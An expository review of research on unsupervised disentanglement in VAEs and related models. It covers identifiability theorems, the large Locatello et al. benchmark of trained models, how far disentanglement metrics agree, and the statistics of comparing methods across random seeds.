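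Rolínek and colleagues proved that at every optimum of their simplified loss, small changes in different codes change the output in perpendicular directions. This resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions in which data vary most. They assume that the inventors of the VAE chose separate noise for convenience, which is why their title includes "by accident".

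If the explanation is right, allowing the noise in different codes to be correlated should reduce disentanglement. Rolínek and colleagues tested this on dSprites with a variant of MIG. An ordinary β-VAE scored 0.33 on average. With correlated noise it scored 0.12, only slightly above the 0.09 scored by a plain autoencoder, which has neither noise nor a KL term.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, ran a similar test with an even more flexible noise distribution and more metrics. Their second data set, Shapes3D, consists of computer-drawn pictures of a solid object in a coloured room. The averages over ten random seeds were:

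| Score | dSprites, separate noise | dSprites, flexible noise | Shapes3D, separate noise | Shapes3D, flexible noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE score | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| FactorVAE score | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| MIG | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| SAP | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| DCI-D | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

All five scores fell on both data sets, although the drop in the FactorVAE score on dSprites was smaller than the usual variation between seeds. The pressure towards independent codes was the same in both versions, so independence cannot be the whole explanation. Simon and colleagues add that normalising flows, a family of invertible networks, are under the same pressure and generally do not learn disentangled representations.

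The six methods therefore seem to succeed partly because of the form of the noise they all share, and not only because of the penalties their inventors added.

### Small changes to the pictures that undo disentanglement

A preference for perpendicular directions helps only if the factors of the data happen to act in the directions that the VAE picks. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, suspected that the standard data sets are convenient in just this way. To test it, they altered the pictures slightly and left the factors as they were:

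1. They trained β-VAEs from several random starts and picked one with disentangled codes and one with entangled codes.
2. They trained another network to add a faint pattern to each picture. The pattern depended on the picture's factor values, and its purpose was to make the pictures easier to reconstruct from the entangled codes and harder from the disentangled ones.
3. They trained new models on the altered pictures.

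On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, no pixel changed by more than 0.1 in dSprites or 0.175 in Shapes3D. As a control, they added random noise of the same size. The average MIG over ten seeds was:

| Method | dSprites: original | altered | noise | Shapes3D: original | altered | noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
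| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On Shapes3D, the β-VAE lost most of its score on the altered pictures and none on the noisy ones. The dSprites result is less clear, because noise alone also lowered the scores, and FactorVAE did worse with noise than with the designed pattern. Retuning the methods did not solve the problem on Shapes3D. A much higher regularisation strength restored some of the score, but only once the models had begun to shut down codes they needed.

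The alterations did not hurt the performance of PCL (permutation contrastive learning), which is not a VAE. This supports the idea that the alterations caused problems because of a weakness particular to VAEs. But PCL learns from extra information, the order of pictures in a sequence, so the result doesn't show that it can disentangle unordered pictures.

Zietlow and colleagues stress that their experiment does not implement Theorem 1, which changes the factors while keeping the pictures identical. They kept the same factors and altered the pictures slightly. A β-VAE that recovers the factors of Shapes3D might fail on such nearly identical pictures, so a high score on a standard data set is weak evidence that the method will work on another. They left open whether photographs have the same convenient structure.

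### Conditions under which no labels are needed

Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, found that two assumptions are enough to guarantee that unsupervised disentanglement can succeed. The factors must not be normally distributed, and the generator must be locally isometric, meaning that small steps of equal size in the factors change the picture by the same amount, whatever their direction. The equation for this is JᵀJ = I, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to the factors. The condition need only hold after a suitable rescaling of each factor, so size, for example, can be measured in centimetres or on a logarithmic scale.

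Their method combines two older algorithms. The first, Hessian eigenmaps, finds the main directions of variation among each picture's nearest neighbours and fits these patches together into one map. If the generator is locally isometric, the map recovers the true factors up to a linear mixture. The second, ordinary linear ICA, can then separate the factors if they are not normally distributed. For pictures of a white square moving on a black background, Hessian eigenmaps finds the square's position in tilted coordinates, and ICA straightens them.

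Horan and colleagues also tested the method on eight sets of realistic pictures from the image generator StyleGAN2, each with two known factors. The method worked on all eight sets, while the autoencoders they tried, including a basic β-VAE, did no better than PCA. For pictures of a cat that vary in pose and fur colour, the average correlation between codes and factors was 0.97 for the method and 0.39 for one of the autoencoders. However, they did not tune the autoencoders exhaustively, and they supplied 3,000 pictures for only two factors, which is a very dense sample. The factors were also directions that PCA had found inside the generator, which may fit the isometry assumption better than factors a person would list.

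Horan and colleagues say that their result does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because isometry is itself an inductive bias, though a fairly general one. An isometric generator can approximate any smooth set of images as closely as one likes, but the factors it uses may not be the ones people care about.

Simon and colleagues' main condition is weaker than isometry. Different factors must change the picture in perpendicular directions, but by any amount, so JᵀJ only has to be diagonal. They prove that the factors are then identifiable, up to reordering and rescaling, if they are independent and at most one is normally distributed. The proof also assumes that the generator is invertible and very smooth, and that when two permitted generators describe the same data, any difference in how their directions turn already shows when one varies the factors one at a time. It is hard to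 see how one would check this last condition for photographs.

Their second result drops the assumption that factors are independent, which at first makes the ambiguity worse. If factors may depend on each other in any way, the observed data can themselves be called the factors. Simon and colleagues therefore require that every combination of factor values be possible, even if some are rare. In their example of a ball on a rectangular field, the ball's position along the length and across the width meets this condition, but its distance and angle from the centre do not, because the ball can be very far from the centre only in the directions of the corners. Perpendicularity alone would not distinguish the two descriptions, since moving outwards is also perpendicular to moving around the centre.

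To test both results, Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalising flows on artificial data with three, six or nine factors, half of the flows with a penalty for directions that are not perpendicular. All the flows fitted the data about equally well. Those without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors, and those with it often came close to perfect recovery, whether or not the factors were independent. The failures illustrate Theorem 1 directly, because those flows fitted the data well without finding the right factors. There is less evidence that the penalty would work on real pictures, since the artificial data was built to satisfy the paper's assumptions.

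They present their work as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. It refutes the loose version of that view but not the theorem, which allows for success when the generator is restricted. Other researchers are looking for further restrictions, in papers such as *Mechanistic Independence* (2025), *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025), which takes a geometric approach, and *Beyond ICA* (2026), which relies on symmetry breaking. Other results use extra information, such as labels or paired images. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reviews several of these and still describes unsupervised disentanglement as generally unidentifiable without additional structure.

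## Twelve thousand trained models and how far the scores agreed

The theorem does not rule out methods that happen to favour the right description, so only experiments can show how well the six methods do in practice. Locatello and colleagues originally planned a neutral benchmark of methods and scores, but they say the results led them to challenge the field's assumptions instead. They computed every score for every model, so their experiment was also a large test of whether the scores agree.

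### The design

The 2018 study trained six methods on each of seven data sets at six regularisation strengths, with 50 random seeds for each combination. That makes 6 × 6 × 50 = 1,800 models per data set and 12,600 in total. Each model has six scores, so there are 75,600 scores to compare. Repeating the experiment would take about two and a half years on one graphics processor of the time.

Apart from the method, its strength and the seed, they kept everything the same. Every model used the same convolutional network with ten codes, the same optimiser, batches of 64 images and 300,000 training steps. The strengths were:

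| Method | What the setting controls | Values |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | weight of the KL term | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 16 |
| AnnealedVAE | final value of the target C | 5, 10, 25, 50, 75, 100 |
| FactorVAE | weight of the total correlation | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 100 |
| β-TCVAE | weight of the total correlation | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II | weight of the covariance penalty | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 |

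They chose these values in advance, partly from the original papers, and did not add others after seeing the results. They made the ranges wide so that each method would have a useful setting on each data set. The models therefore also include many with poor settings, as well as ordinary VAEs (β-VAE with β = 1), and this mix affects the correlations reported later.

Six of the seven data sets are synthetic:

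| Data set | Pictures |
|---|---|
| dSprites | a white shape on a black background |
| Color-dSprites | the same shapes, each in a random colour |
| Noisy-dSprites | the same shapes on a background of random noise |
| Scream-dSprites | the same shapes on random patches of Munch's painting *The Scream* |
| Shapes3D | a computer-drawn object in a coloured room |
| Cars3D | computer-drawn cars, seen from different angles |
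| SmallNORB | photographs of toys, under different angles and lighting |

The three variants of dSprites each add variation that does not count as a factor. In Color-dSprites, for instance, the program picks a new colour each time it draws a picture, but the scores still cover only shape, size, rotation and position.

All seven data sets have a small number of independent, discrete factors, and each factor's values are equally common. Locatello and colleagues list this among the limits of their study, along with using only images and a single network design.

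### Which scores agreed in 2018

Locatello and colleagues calculated the Spearman rank correlation for each of the 15 pairs among the six scores, over the models trained on each data set. All the scores except Modularity correlated with each other. The researchers describe the correlations as strong on dSprites, Color-dSprites and Scream-dSprites, and as mild on the other four data sets.

The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores agreed especially closely, as one would expect, since both identify a fixed factor from its effect on the codes. The other especially close pair was MIG and DCI-D, which is more surprising because their correlation on the three apple networks was −0.5. MIG agreed less with SAP than with DCI-D, even though MIG and SAP both measure compactness.

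It is also odd that the Modularity score correlates poorly with DCI-D, since both measure modularity. This is probably partly because nearly dead codes count fully in the Modularity score but hardly at all in DCI-D.

### Two models that look alike

Locatello and colleagues examined the agreement between scores more closely in the 2020 journal version of their study. They added an eighth data set, MPI3D, which contains real pictures of a robotic arm, bringing the number of models to 14,400. They also added a seventh score, the Interventional Robustness Score (IRS).

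The IRS measures how far a code moves when its own factor stays fixed and another factor changes. It takes the largest movement caused by any value of the other factor, averages this over the values of the code's own factor, divides by the largest movement possible when no factor is fixed, and subtracts the result from 1. A code that records only size does not move when colour changes, so it scores 1.

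In theory, the IRS should measure the same thing as the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, at least when the factors are independent. In the experiment, it correlated only weakly with those two scores and with the others. Locatello and colleagues suspect that the way it is calculated is responsible. One cause could be that it relies on the largest movement, so a single unusual factor value can lower the score of an otherwise steady code.

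They also looked for individual models on which the older scores disagreed, and published one pair from Shapes3D. In both models, they varied one code at a time and looked at the decoded pictures. The two seemed about equally disentangled, and the DIP-VAE-I model was arguably the better one, because one code of the FactorVAE model changed the object's shape slightly along with its main factor. The scores were:

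| Model | MIG | DCI-D |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.33 | 0.94 |

The FactorVAE model scores twice as high as the DIP-VAE-I model on MIG but clearly lower on DCI-D. The apple networks suggest an explanation. Shapes3D has six factors and the models have ten codes, and Kumar and colleagues had warned that DIP-VAE-I may split a factor across several codes when it has more codes than it needs. Such a model would resemble Copied, which is penalized by MIG but not by DCI-D. The FactorVAE model mixes factors slightly, which would mainly lower its DCI-D score.

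Locatello and colleagues say that searching for large disagreements can turn up similar pairs for other scores. Because they searched for this pair, we can't use it to judge how common such cases are. But it shows that two scores can correlate strongly over many models and still rank two good models in opposite orders.

### One matrix, several summaries

When two of the four matrix scores disagree, the cause could be either the matrix or the formula that summarises it. To separate the two, Locatello and colleagues applied every summary formula to each of three matrices (importance in boosted trees, mutual information, and the accuracy of a linear SVM). They included the formula for DCI completeness, which measures compactness.

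With the matrix held the same, the summaries sorted themselves by property:

- The summaries of MIG, SAP and DCI completeness always correlated strongly with each other.
- The DCI-D summary correlated less with MIG and SAP, and did so consistently.
- The correlation of the Modularity summary with the others changed dramatically from one matrix to another.

The agreement between the MIG and SAP summaries is very weak evidence, because their formulas are nearly the same. Completeness is a better test because it uses an entropy over all the codes, as DCI-D does over all the factors. It still agreed more with MIG and SAP than with DCI-D. All three compare codes for each factor.

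In the 2018 result, MIG was closer to DCI-D than to SAP, but MIG and SAP had used different matrices. When they use the same matrix, MIG is closer to SAP, as their definitions suggest. The 2018 result therefore need not mean that MIG and DCI-D measure nearly the same property. Locatello and colleagues conclude that differences in how the scores estimate the relations between factors and codes had confounded the original comparison.

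### One summary, several matrices

They then kept the summary the same and changed the matrix. Each summary generally ranked the models differently depending on which of the three matrices it used, so the matrices did not contain the same information. The size of the difference depended on the data set. Rankings from the MIG and SAP summaries changed less than those from the DCI-D and Modularity summaries.

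To see where the matrices differ, Locatello and colleagues drew each one as a network of weighted links between factors and codes. They removed all links below a threshold, gradually raised the threshold, and recorded which factors remained connected through a shared code. For one of the Shapes3D models they had compared by eye, the tree matrix and the mutual information matrix had the same largest entries, although mutual information understated some weaker relations. The SVM matrix shared some large entries but had a long tail of smaller ones. They think this tail comes from chance correlations and from difficulties in fitting a threshold to each code, and that it weakened the correlation between MIG and SAP in the original comparison.

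Part of the tail is there by construction. An SVM that learns nothing from a code still guesses right some of the time, so even a dead code has an accuracy well above 0. The apple networks show how much this can matter. If we put the SVM accuracies into the DCI-D summary, each live code of Separate has an entry of 1 for its own factor and 0.5 for the other. Its shares are ⅔ and ⅓, which gives it a score of only 0.08. The eight dead codes have entries of 0.5 and 0.5, so each scores 0, and together they have 8/11 of the weight. The average is 0.02. For all three networks, the DCI-D summary gives:

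| Network | Boosted trees | Mutual information | SVM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Copied | 1 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Merged | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

On the SVM matrix, a perfectly disentangled network scores close to zero, and Copied scores higher only because it has one more live code. The standard DCI-D does not use this matrix, so its published values don't have this problem. The MIG and SAP summaries may have held up better because they subtract one code's entry from another's, which cancels out any guessing level the two codes share.

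Even the two better-behaved matrices can show different faults in the same model. Locatello and colleagues examined the model with the highest DCI-D on Shapes3D. Its most entangled factors were object colour and size according to the trees, but viewing angle and wall colour according to mutual information. On dSprites and Color-dSprites, the matrices agreed about some of the factors that were hardest to separate, but they disagreed considerably on the other data sets. An engineer who wants to know which factor a model handles badly therefore shouldn't rely on one matrix.

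They recommend using the DCI summary with either the tree matrix or the mutual information matrix, and ideally with both. Using both is important because DCI-D is one of the two summaries that change most when the matrix changes.

One sentence in the journal paper's conclusions contradicts the paper's detailed analysis. It states that the metrics "do measure the same notion of disentanglement", whereas the analysis concludes that they measure different notions, compactness and modularity, which generally correlate in practice but are not equivalent. Locatello's later thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, repeats the detailed analysis and its conclusion, so the sentence in the paper is probably missing a "not".

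### How many labelled pictures the scores need

Two scores cannot agree well if each ranks the same models very differently when it is recalculated, so Locatello and colleagues calculated every score twice for the same models and correlated the two rankings. With 10,000 labelled examples, the rankings were similar, so sampling error does not explain the disagreements in the main experiment. With 100 examples, the rankings were much less stable. The FactorVAE score and the IRS were the most stable, followed by DCI-D and MIG.

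SAP, for example, can be unreliable on small samples because it measures the gap between two accuracies, and the error in each accuracy can be as large as that gap. An accuracy measured on 100 pictures has a standard error of up to 0.05, and the average SAP of ordinary VAEs on dSprites was also 0.05 in the experiments of Simon and colleagues. On 5,000 test pictures, the standard error is at most 0.007.

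MIG has a different problem. Its table of counts has 640 cells (20 bins for the code times 32 horizontal positions), and 100 pictures can fill at most 100 of them. Many positions will therefore occur in only one or two bins by chance, which makes an unrelated code look informative.

Labelling 10,000 pictures takes no extra work on a synthetic data set, because the program draws each picture from specified factor values. For photographs, someone usually has to supply the labels. If two papers use small labelled samples and disagree about which of two methods is better, the disagreement may be mostly noise, even if both used the same score.

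### Why scores for different properties still correlate

Although MIG and DCI-D measure different properties, their scores had the strongest correlation of any pair of metrics across the 1,800 dSprites models. Locatello and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of representation the models actually learned.

There are four ways in which factors and codes can correspond:

| Correspondence | Apple example | Compactness | Modularity |
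|---|---|---|---|
| one factor, one code | Separate | high | high |
| one factor, several codes | Copied | low | high |
| several factors, one code | Merged | high | low |
| several factors, several codes | size + colour and size − colour | low | low |

Only the two middle rows can show which of the properties a score measures. Locatello and colleagues found that their models produced the cases in the first and last rows more often than representations like Copied. They consider it possible that compactness and modularity are nearly the same in practice for the representations VAEs learn.

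The VAE loss gives a reason to expect Copied to be uncommon. Every code that carries information adds to the KL term, so a second copy of the size increases that term while giving the decoder little information beyond what the first provides. Locatello and colleagues also see their finding as partial support for the work of Rolínek and colleagues on why VAEs favour particular directions.

The correlation therefore depends partly on the models being VAEs. A different kind of network, or a VAE with many spare codes, might produce more representations like Copied, and then the same scores would correlate less. The correlations on Cars3D and SmallNORB may be mild because the models trained on those data sets had a different mixture of the four cases, rather than because the scores work differently there.

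### What failed models do to a correlation

Two scores can correlate highly across all the models trained on a data set because both are low for the same failed models, even if they rank the best models differently.

Suppose that a share *p* of the models fail so badly that two scores both put them at the bottom. Suppose also that the two scores are completely unrelated among the remaining models, and among the failed ones. The Spearman correlation over the whole pool is then about 3*p*(1 − *p*):

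| Share of failed models | Correlation over all models | Correlation among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| one sixth | 0.42 | 0 |
| one third | 0.67 | 0 |
| half | 0.75 | 0 |

The formula can be derived by expressing each rank as a fraction between 0 and 1. The failed models have an average rank of *p*/2 and the others (1 + *p*)/2, so the two averages always differ by ½. This difference contributes *p*(1 − *p*)/4 to the covariance of the two rankings. Dividing that contribution by 1/12, the variance of evenly spread ranks, gives the formula 3*p*(1 − *p*).

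With 1,800 models, half of them failures, the two scores would have a correlation of 0.75. But the best model by one score could rank anywhere in the top 900 by the other.

This is an extreme case, and nothing suggests that the real scores were unrelated among the good models. But the pool did contain failures. Locatello and colleagues report that AnnealedVAE, which supplied 300 of the 1,800 models trained on Scream-dSprites, performed poorly there. If all 300 had failed, they alone could have produced a correlation of about 0.4. Scream-dSprites is one of the three data sets on which the scores correlated strongly, although in other respects it was among the hardest. In the sample reconstructions that Locatello and colleagues inspected, the models had lost the shape altogether.

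The published correlations cover all the models trained on a data set, so they do not measure how well the scores agree about the top tenth. That figure would be more useful to someone comparing two new methods, since a paper rarely compares a good method with one that has plainly failed. In the same study, settings chosen with one score did less well when judged by another, which is an indirect warning that the scores may disagree about the best models.

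A correlation over all the models is still useful for some purposes. If a model ranks near the bottom on five scores, it is probably entangled. The choice of score hardly matters in that case, but it matters much more when the models are all reasonably good, like the two from Shapes3D.

### How later researchers used the agreement

Locatello and colleagues released their code as a library, disentanglement_lib, together with more than 10,000 of the trained models. Other researchers could then calculate all the scores in the same way, which removed many of the implementation differences that had made earlier papers hard to compare. The finding that most scores correlated also made it easier to treat them as measures of a single quantity.

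In *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022), Cao, Nai and colleagues wrote that because disentanglement has no accepted definition, the empirical agreement of the metrics is the basis for measuring it. They cited the 2018 experiment as having found good agreement among all the scores except Modularity, and they took their scoring code and many of their trained models from the library.

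This is a generous reading of the original result. The scores agreed strongly on three data sets, all versions of dSprites, and mildly on the other four. The reading also concludes more than agreement alone can support. Scores can correlate because they measure the same property, but also because they measure different properties that rarely occur separately in the models, or because they all detect the same failures. The journal version had explained two years earlier that properties rarely occurring separately could produce such a correlation.

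Cao and colleagues also found a case where the scores disagreed. They scored BYOL, a method that trains a network to give similar representations to altered versions of the same picture. Such methods need many codes to train well, and this model had 1,000 instead of ten. On SmallNORB, it did much better on the BetaVAE score, the FactorVAE score and DCI-D than on MIG and SAP. The five scores still broadly agreed for the low-dimensional VAEs on the same data set.

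The split matches the two properties. The three favourable scores do not penalise copies, whereas MIG and SAP do, and with 1,000 codes it is hard for the best code to score far above the second-best. Cao and colleagues regard both groups of scores as misleading for such large representations. Their result also fits the 2020 explanation, since a network with 1,000 codes and a handful of factors can hold far more copies than any model in the original experiment.

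## The same models and whether any method was better

Each model in the 2018 experiment used a particular method, regularisation strength and random seed, so the scores also show how much each of these choices mattered. Locatello and colleagues concluded that "random seeds and hyperparameters seem to matter more than the model choice" (the hyperparameter here is the regularisation strength). They repeated this conclusion in the 2020 journal version.

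### How much the method explained

The main evidence is an analysis of the variance in the scores, which is their average squared distance from the overall mean. The analysis measures how much smaller this average is when each model's score is compared with the mean for its method instead.

In an invented example, method A's two models score 0.4 and 0.6, and method B's two models score 0.5 and 0.7. The squared distances from the overall mean of 0.55 add up to 0.05. The squared distances from each method's own mean (0.5 for A and 0.6 for B) add up to 0.04. The method therefore explains the remaining 0.01, or 20% of the variance.

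For each of the six scores on each of the seven data sets, Locatello and colleagues calculated how much of the variance they could explain by predicting each model's score from the average for its method. They then repeated the calculation with a separate average for every combination of method and regularization strength. On average, method alone explained 37% of the variance, and method and strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% is variation among models that differ only in their random seed.

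These averages hide a wide spread. For each data set, the table gives the average over the six scores, with the lowest and highest in brackets:

| Data set | Method alone | Method and strength |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy-dSprites | 19% (6–41) | 32% (20–50) |
| Shapes3D | 20% (10–31) | 56% (35–78) |
| Cars3D | 25% (1–37) | 40% (4–69) |
| Color-dSprites | 33% (23–52) | 64% (40–80) |
| dSprites | 34% (26–47) | 60% (39–77) |
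| Scream-dSprites | 63% (45–89) | 77% (66–93) |
| SmallNORB | 65% (58–71) | 83% (72–89) |

The lowest figures are for the BetaVAE score on Cars3D, where the method explained 1% of the variation and method and strength together explained 4%. With 36 averages and 1,800 models, the two together would appear to explain about 2% by chance even if neither mattered. The figures may be so low because Cars3D has only three factors, so nearly all the models may have had about the same high score. The highest figures are for DCI-D on SmallNORB, where the method explained 71%, method and strength together explained 89%, and the seed accounted for the remaining 11%.

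So it is wrong to say in general that the method hardly matters. On average, the method accounted for 37 percentage points and the strength added 22. The seed's share was only slightly larger than the method's. Seeds and strengths matter much more than the method only when counted together.

If the method explains 37% of a score's variance, the average scores of two of the six methods typically differ by about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the scores within one method, a gap that an engineer would usually want to know about.

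The average depends heavily on two data sets. Without Scream-dSprites and SmallNORB, the method explains 26% of the variance, and method and strength together explain 50%. A single bad method can also produce a high figure. If five methods were equally good and the sixth scored 3.3 standard deviations lower, the method would explain 60% of the variance, although the choice among the other five would make no difference. Something like this may have happened on Scream-dSprites, where AnnealedVAE did poorly.

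The percentages also depend on which strengths the researchers tried. A wider range includes more bad settings, which adds variation within each method and lowers the share explained by the choice of method.

The seed's share also differs between scores, averaging 27% for DCI-D and 51% for SAP across the data sets. A comparison using SAP therefore needs more runs than one using DCI-D.

### Overlapping scores

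Locatello and colleagues also plotted the scores of each method's 300 models on each data set. The methods' score ranges overlapped heavily. Some methods reached higher maximum scores on particular data sets and metrics, but no method was consistently better.

In many cases, a good run with a bad strength beat a bad run with a good one. Going by the average variance figures, the mean scores for two strengths of the same method typically differ by roughly 1.1 times the standard deviation between seeds. If the scores follow a bell curve, a run with the worse strength beats a run with the better one about one time in five.

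### Penalties on one set of codes and scores on another

The methods may not have differed more partly because most of their penalties act on the sampled codes, which include the encoder's noise and go unused after training. All six metrics in the study score the encoder's means instead.

Locatello and colleagues measured the total correlation of both kinds of code. They encoded 10,000 images with each model, fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the codes, and calculated the total correlation of that distribution. For the sampled codes, it generally fell as the strength rose, so the penalties worked as intended. For the means, it often rose:

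| Method | Total correlation of the means |
|---|---|
| β-VAE, β-TCVAE | rose substantially with the strength |
| FactorVAE | rose, but less |
| AnnealedVAE | very high overall |
| DIP-VAE-II | low on some data sets, such as Shapes3D, but not on dSprites |
| DIP-VAE-I | low throughout |

DIP-VAE-I is the exception because it penalises the covariance of the means directly.

The encoder's noise can make sampled codes nearly uncorrelated even when their means are strongly correlated. For example, if the means of two codes each have a variance of 0.1 and their correlation is 0.9, their covariance is 0.09. If the encoder adds independent noise with a variance of 0.9 to each, the sampled codes have a variance of 1 but the same covariance, so their correlation is only 0.09. For two normally distributed codes with correlation ρ, the total correlation is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which is 0.83 nats for the means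 and 0.004 nats for the sampled codes.

This can't fully explain why no method was consistently better than the others, because DIP-VAE-I wasn't either, even though it kept its means uncorrelated. Uncorrelated codes can still be entangled, like the sum-and-difference codes for position.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose, as an invented example, that one method scores better than another on average by half a standard deviation, and that the scores of each follow a bell curve with the same spread. If a researcher trains each method once, the difference between the two scores has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the worse method comes out ahead 36% of the time.

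More runs help, but slowly. The last column gives the chance that a standard test at the 5% level detects the difference:

| Runs of each method | Worse method has the higher average | Test detects the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 6% |
| 5 | 21% | 12% |
| 10 | 13% | 20% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 71% |
| 63 | 0.3% | 80% |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two methods, a researcher needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² runs of each. For d = 0.5, this gives 63 runs. With ten runs of each method, the difference must be at least about 1.25 standard deviations for the researcher to have that chance.

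A gap of half a standard deviation between methods is realistic for some of the scores in the 2018 study. If the six methods typically differed by that much, the choice of method would explain about 9% of the variance in scores. It actually explained 10% for SAP on Shapes3D and 11% for MIG on Noisy-dSprites.

Reporting only the best run makes the comparison even less reliable. Suppose a new method and an old one are equally good, and a researcher compares the best of ten runs of the new one with a single run of the old one. The new method has a 10 in 11 chance of scoring higher, because each of the eleven runs is equally likely to be the best.

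Giving both methods ten runs is fairer, but comparing the best runs still favours unreliable methods. The best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

| Method | Average score | Standard deviation | Expected best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

B's best run scores higher than A's, but someone who trains each method once should expect a higher score from A. Locatello and colleagues object to reporting the best run because it shows only that a good model exists and does not help anyone find it.

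### Limits of the 2018 comparison

Every model used the same network with ten codes, so the comparison is fair in the sense that only the penalty and its strength differ. But a method that needs a different network or more codes could not perform at its best.

The researchers acknowledge that particular methods might have done better with strengths other than the six they fixed in advance. They wrote all the methods from scratch, and left out DIP-VAE-II's penalty on third-order moments because the original paper gave no details on implementing it. Most of the images were synthetic, so the results may not carry over to photographs.

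Later results give the strongest reason not to extend the conclusion beyond these six methods. Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare their own method with ten others in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching*. Their method uses flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise gradually into data. On MPI3D-toy, a computer-drawn version of the robotic arm pictures, it has a FactorVAE score of 0.931, while β-TCVAE has 0.179, each with a standard deviation of 0.017. Unlucky seeds could not plausibly account for a gap that large.

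However, the two methods differ in more than their training objective. For example, the flow-matching method starts from a pretrained image encoder. The data set has seven factors, so guessing alone would score about 0.14. β-TCVAE had therefore learned almost nothing that this score measures, and the results table does not show whether the method or its settings caused this.

### How papers of 2025 and 2026 compare methods

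*Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for sequences, such as videos, music and air-quality records. It compares six methods, including its own new method, SSM-SKD, on six data sets with up to ten scores, which is a broader comparison than most papers offer.

They tuned each method by sampling about 100 combinations of settings and keeping the one that did best on validation data. This step used the factor labels, so the results show what each method can do with supervised tuning.

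The search could also try more settings for some methods than for others. The published lists of settings allow only 12 combinations for the plain VAE and 48 for β-VAE, but 7,776 for SSM-SKD. If the combinations differed only by luck, the best of 100 would average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 12 only 1.6. SSM-SKD may well be the best method, since some of its leads are large, but part of its advantage could come from more attempts.

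The benchmark's errors are standard errors over five evaluation runs. On 3D Shapes, SSM-SKD scores 0.96 ± 0.0004. An error this small suggests that Barami and colleagues scored the same trained network five times. If so, the error doesn't include the variation between seeds.

SSM-SKD has the highest average on eight of the ten scores, but the order of the other methods depends on the score. M-Swap tests whether a method can keep one factor fixed in a decoded sequence while changing the rest, and DCI-M is a version of DCI-D for groups of codes. SKD, the method that SSM-SKD builds on, comes second on M-Swap (0.69) and last on DCI-M (0.14), while β-VAE comes last on M-Swap (0.66) and second on DCI-M (0.26). The order also depends on the data set. On the average of all scores, the plain VAE beats β-VAE on 3D Shapes (0.93 to 0.82) but loses to it on one version of dSprites (0.52 to 0.70).

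Chi and colleagues use only the FactorVAE score and DCI-D on their synthetic data sets, so they do not compare methods on compactness in their main results. They give standard deviations, but their main text does not state the number of runs. Their method has the highest average DCI-D on all three data sets. The last column below gives the number of runs of each method needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, if the published averages and standard deviations are exact:

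| Data set | New method | Best rival | Gap in standard deviations | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | 0.487 ± 0.034 | 0.414 ± 0.013 | 2.8 | fewer than 5 |
| MPI3D-toy | 0.710 ± 0.022 | 0.685 ± 0.044 | 0.7 | about 30 |
| Shapes3D | 0.977 ± 0.032 | 0.969 ± 0.030 | 0.3 | about 240 |

The lead on Cars3D is convincing, while the one on Shapes3D could easily be chance.

A design choice can change a score by more than these gaps. The new method describes each picture with 20 vectors, each intended for one factor. Its DCI-D on MPI3D-toy is 0.649 with 10 vectors, below the best rival's 0.685, and 0.757 with 30. To tune the weight of their penalty, Chi and colleagues tried five values and chose by training loss, image quality and how distinct the factors' contributions were. This is closer to what someone without labels could do.

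*Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* follows the 2018 study more closely, with ten codes and no factor labels in training. It trains ten models for each version of its method while varying β, so the standard deviations combine the effects of the seed and β. The example pictures come from the best run.

Whether the method improves on β-VAE depends on the metric. On Shapes3D, the version with a β-VAE penalty has a higher DCI-D than β-VAE (0.779 against 0.624) but a lower FactorVAE score (0.836 against 0.883).

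The figures for the rival methods come from Chi and colleagues, but some differ from the ones they report. For EncDiff, a method based on diffusion models, the FactorVAE score on Cars3D is 0.948 in one paper and 0.773 in the other. Chi and colleagues may have revised their results between versions. The mismatches affect the conclusions because the new method's best DCI-D on Cars3D, 0.357, ties for first in its own table but would be behind DyGA, another diffusion method, if DyGA's score were the 0.414 that Chi and colleagues give.

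*From Core to Detail* (2026) reports the variation between seeds and uses three scores, which rank the methods differently. It compares a new method, a normalising flow with a setting λ, with VAEs that use settings from the literature. On Shapes3D, every version of the flow has a lower MIG than three of the VAEs, but the version with λ = 1 has the highest DCI score, 0.52 ± 0.03 against 0.42 ± 0.06 for β-TCVAE. *From Core to Detail* explains that the flow spreads each colour factor evenly over two codes. The Copied apple network shows the same pattern, which MIG penalises and DCI-D does not. A paper could have reported a clear loss for the flow by giving only MIG, or a clear win by giving only DCI, from the same models.

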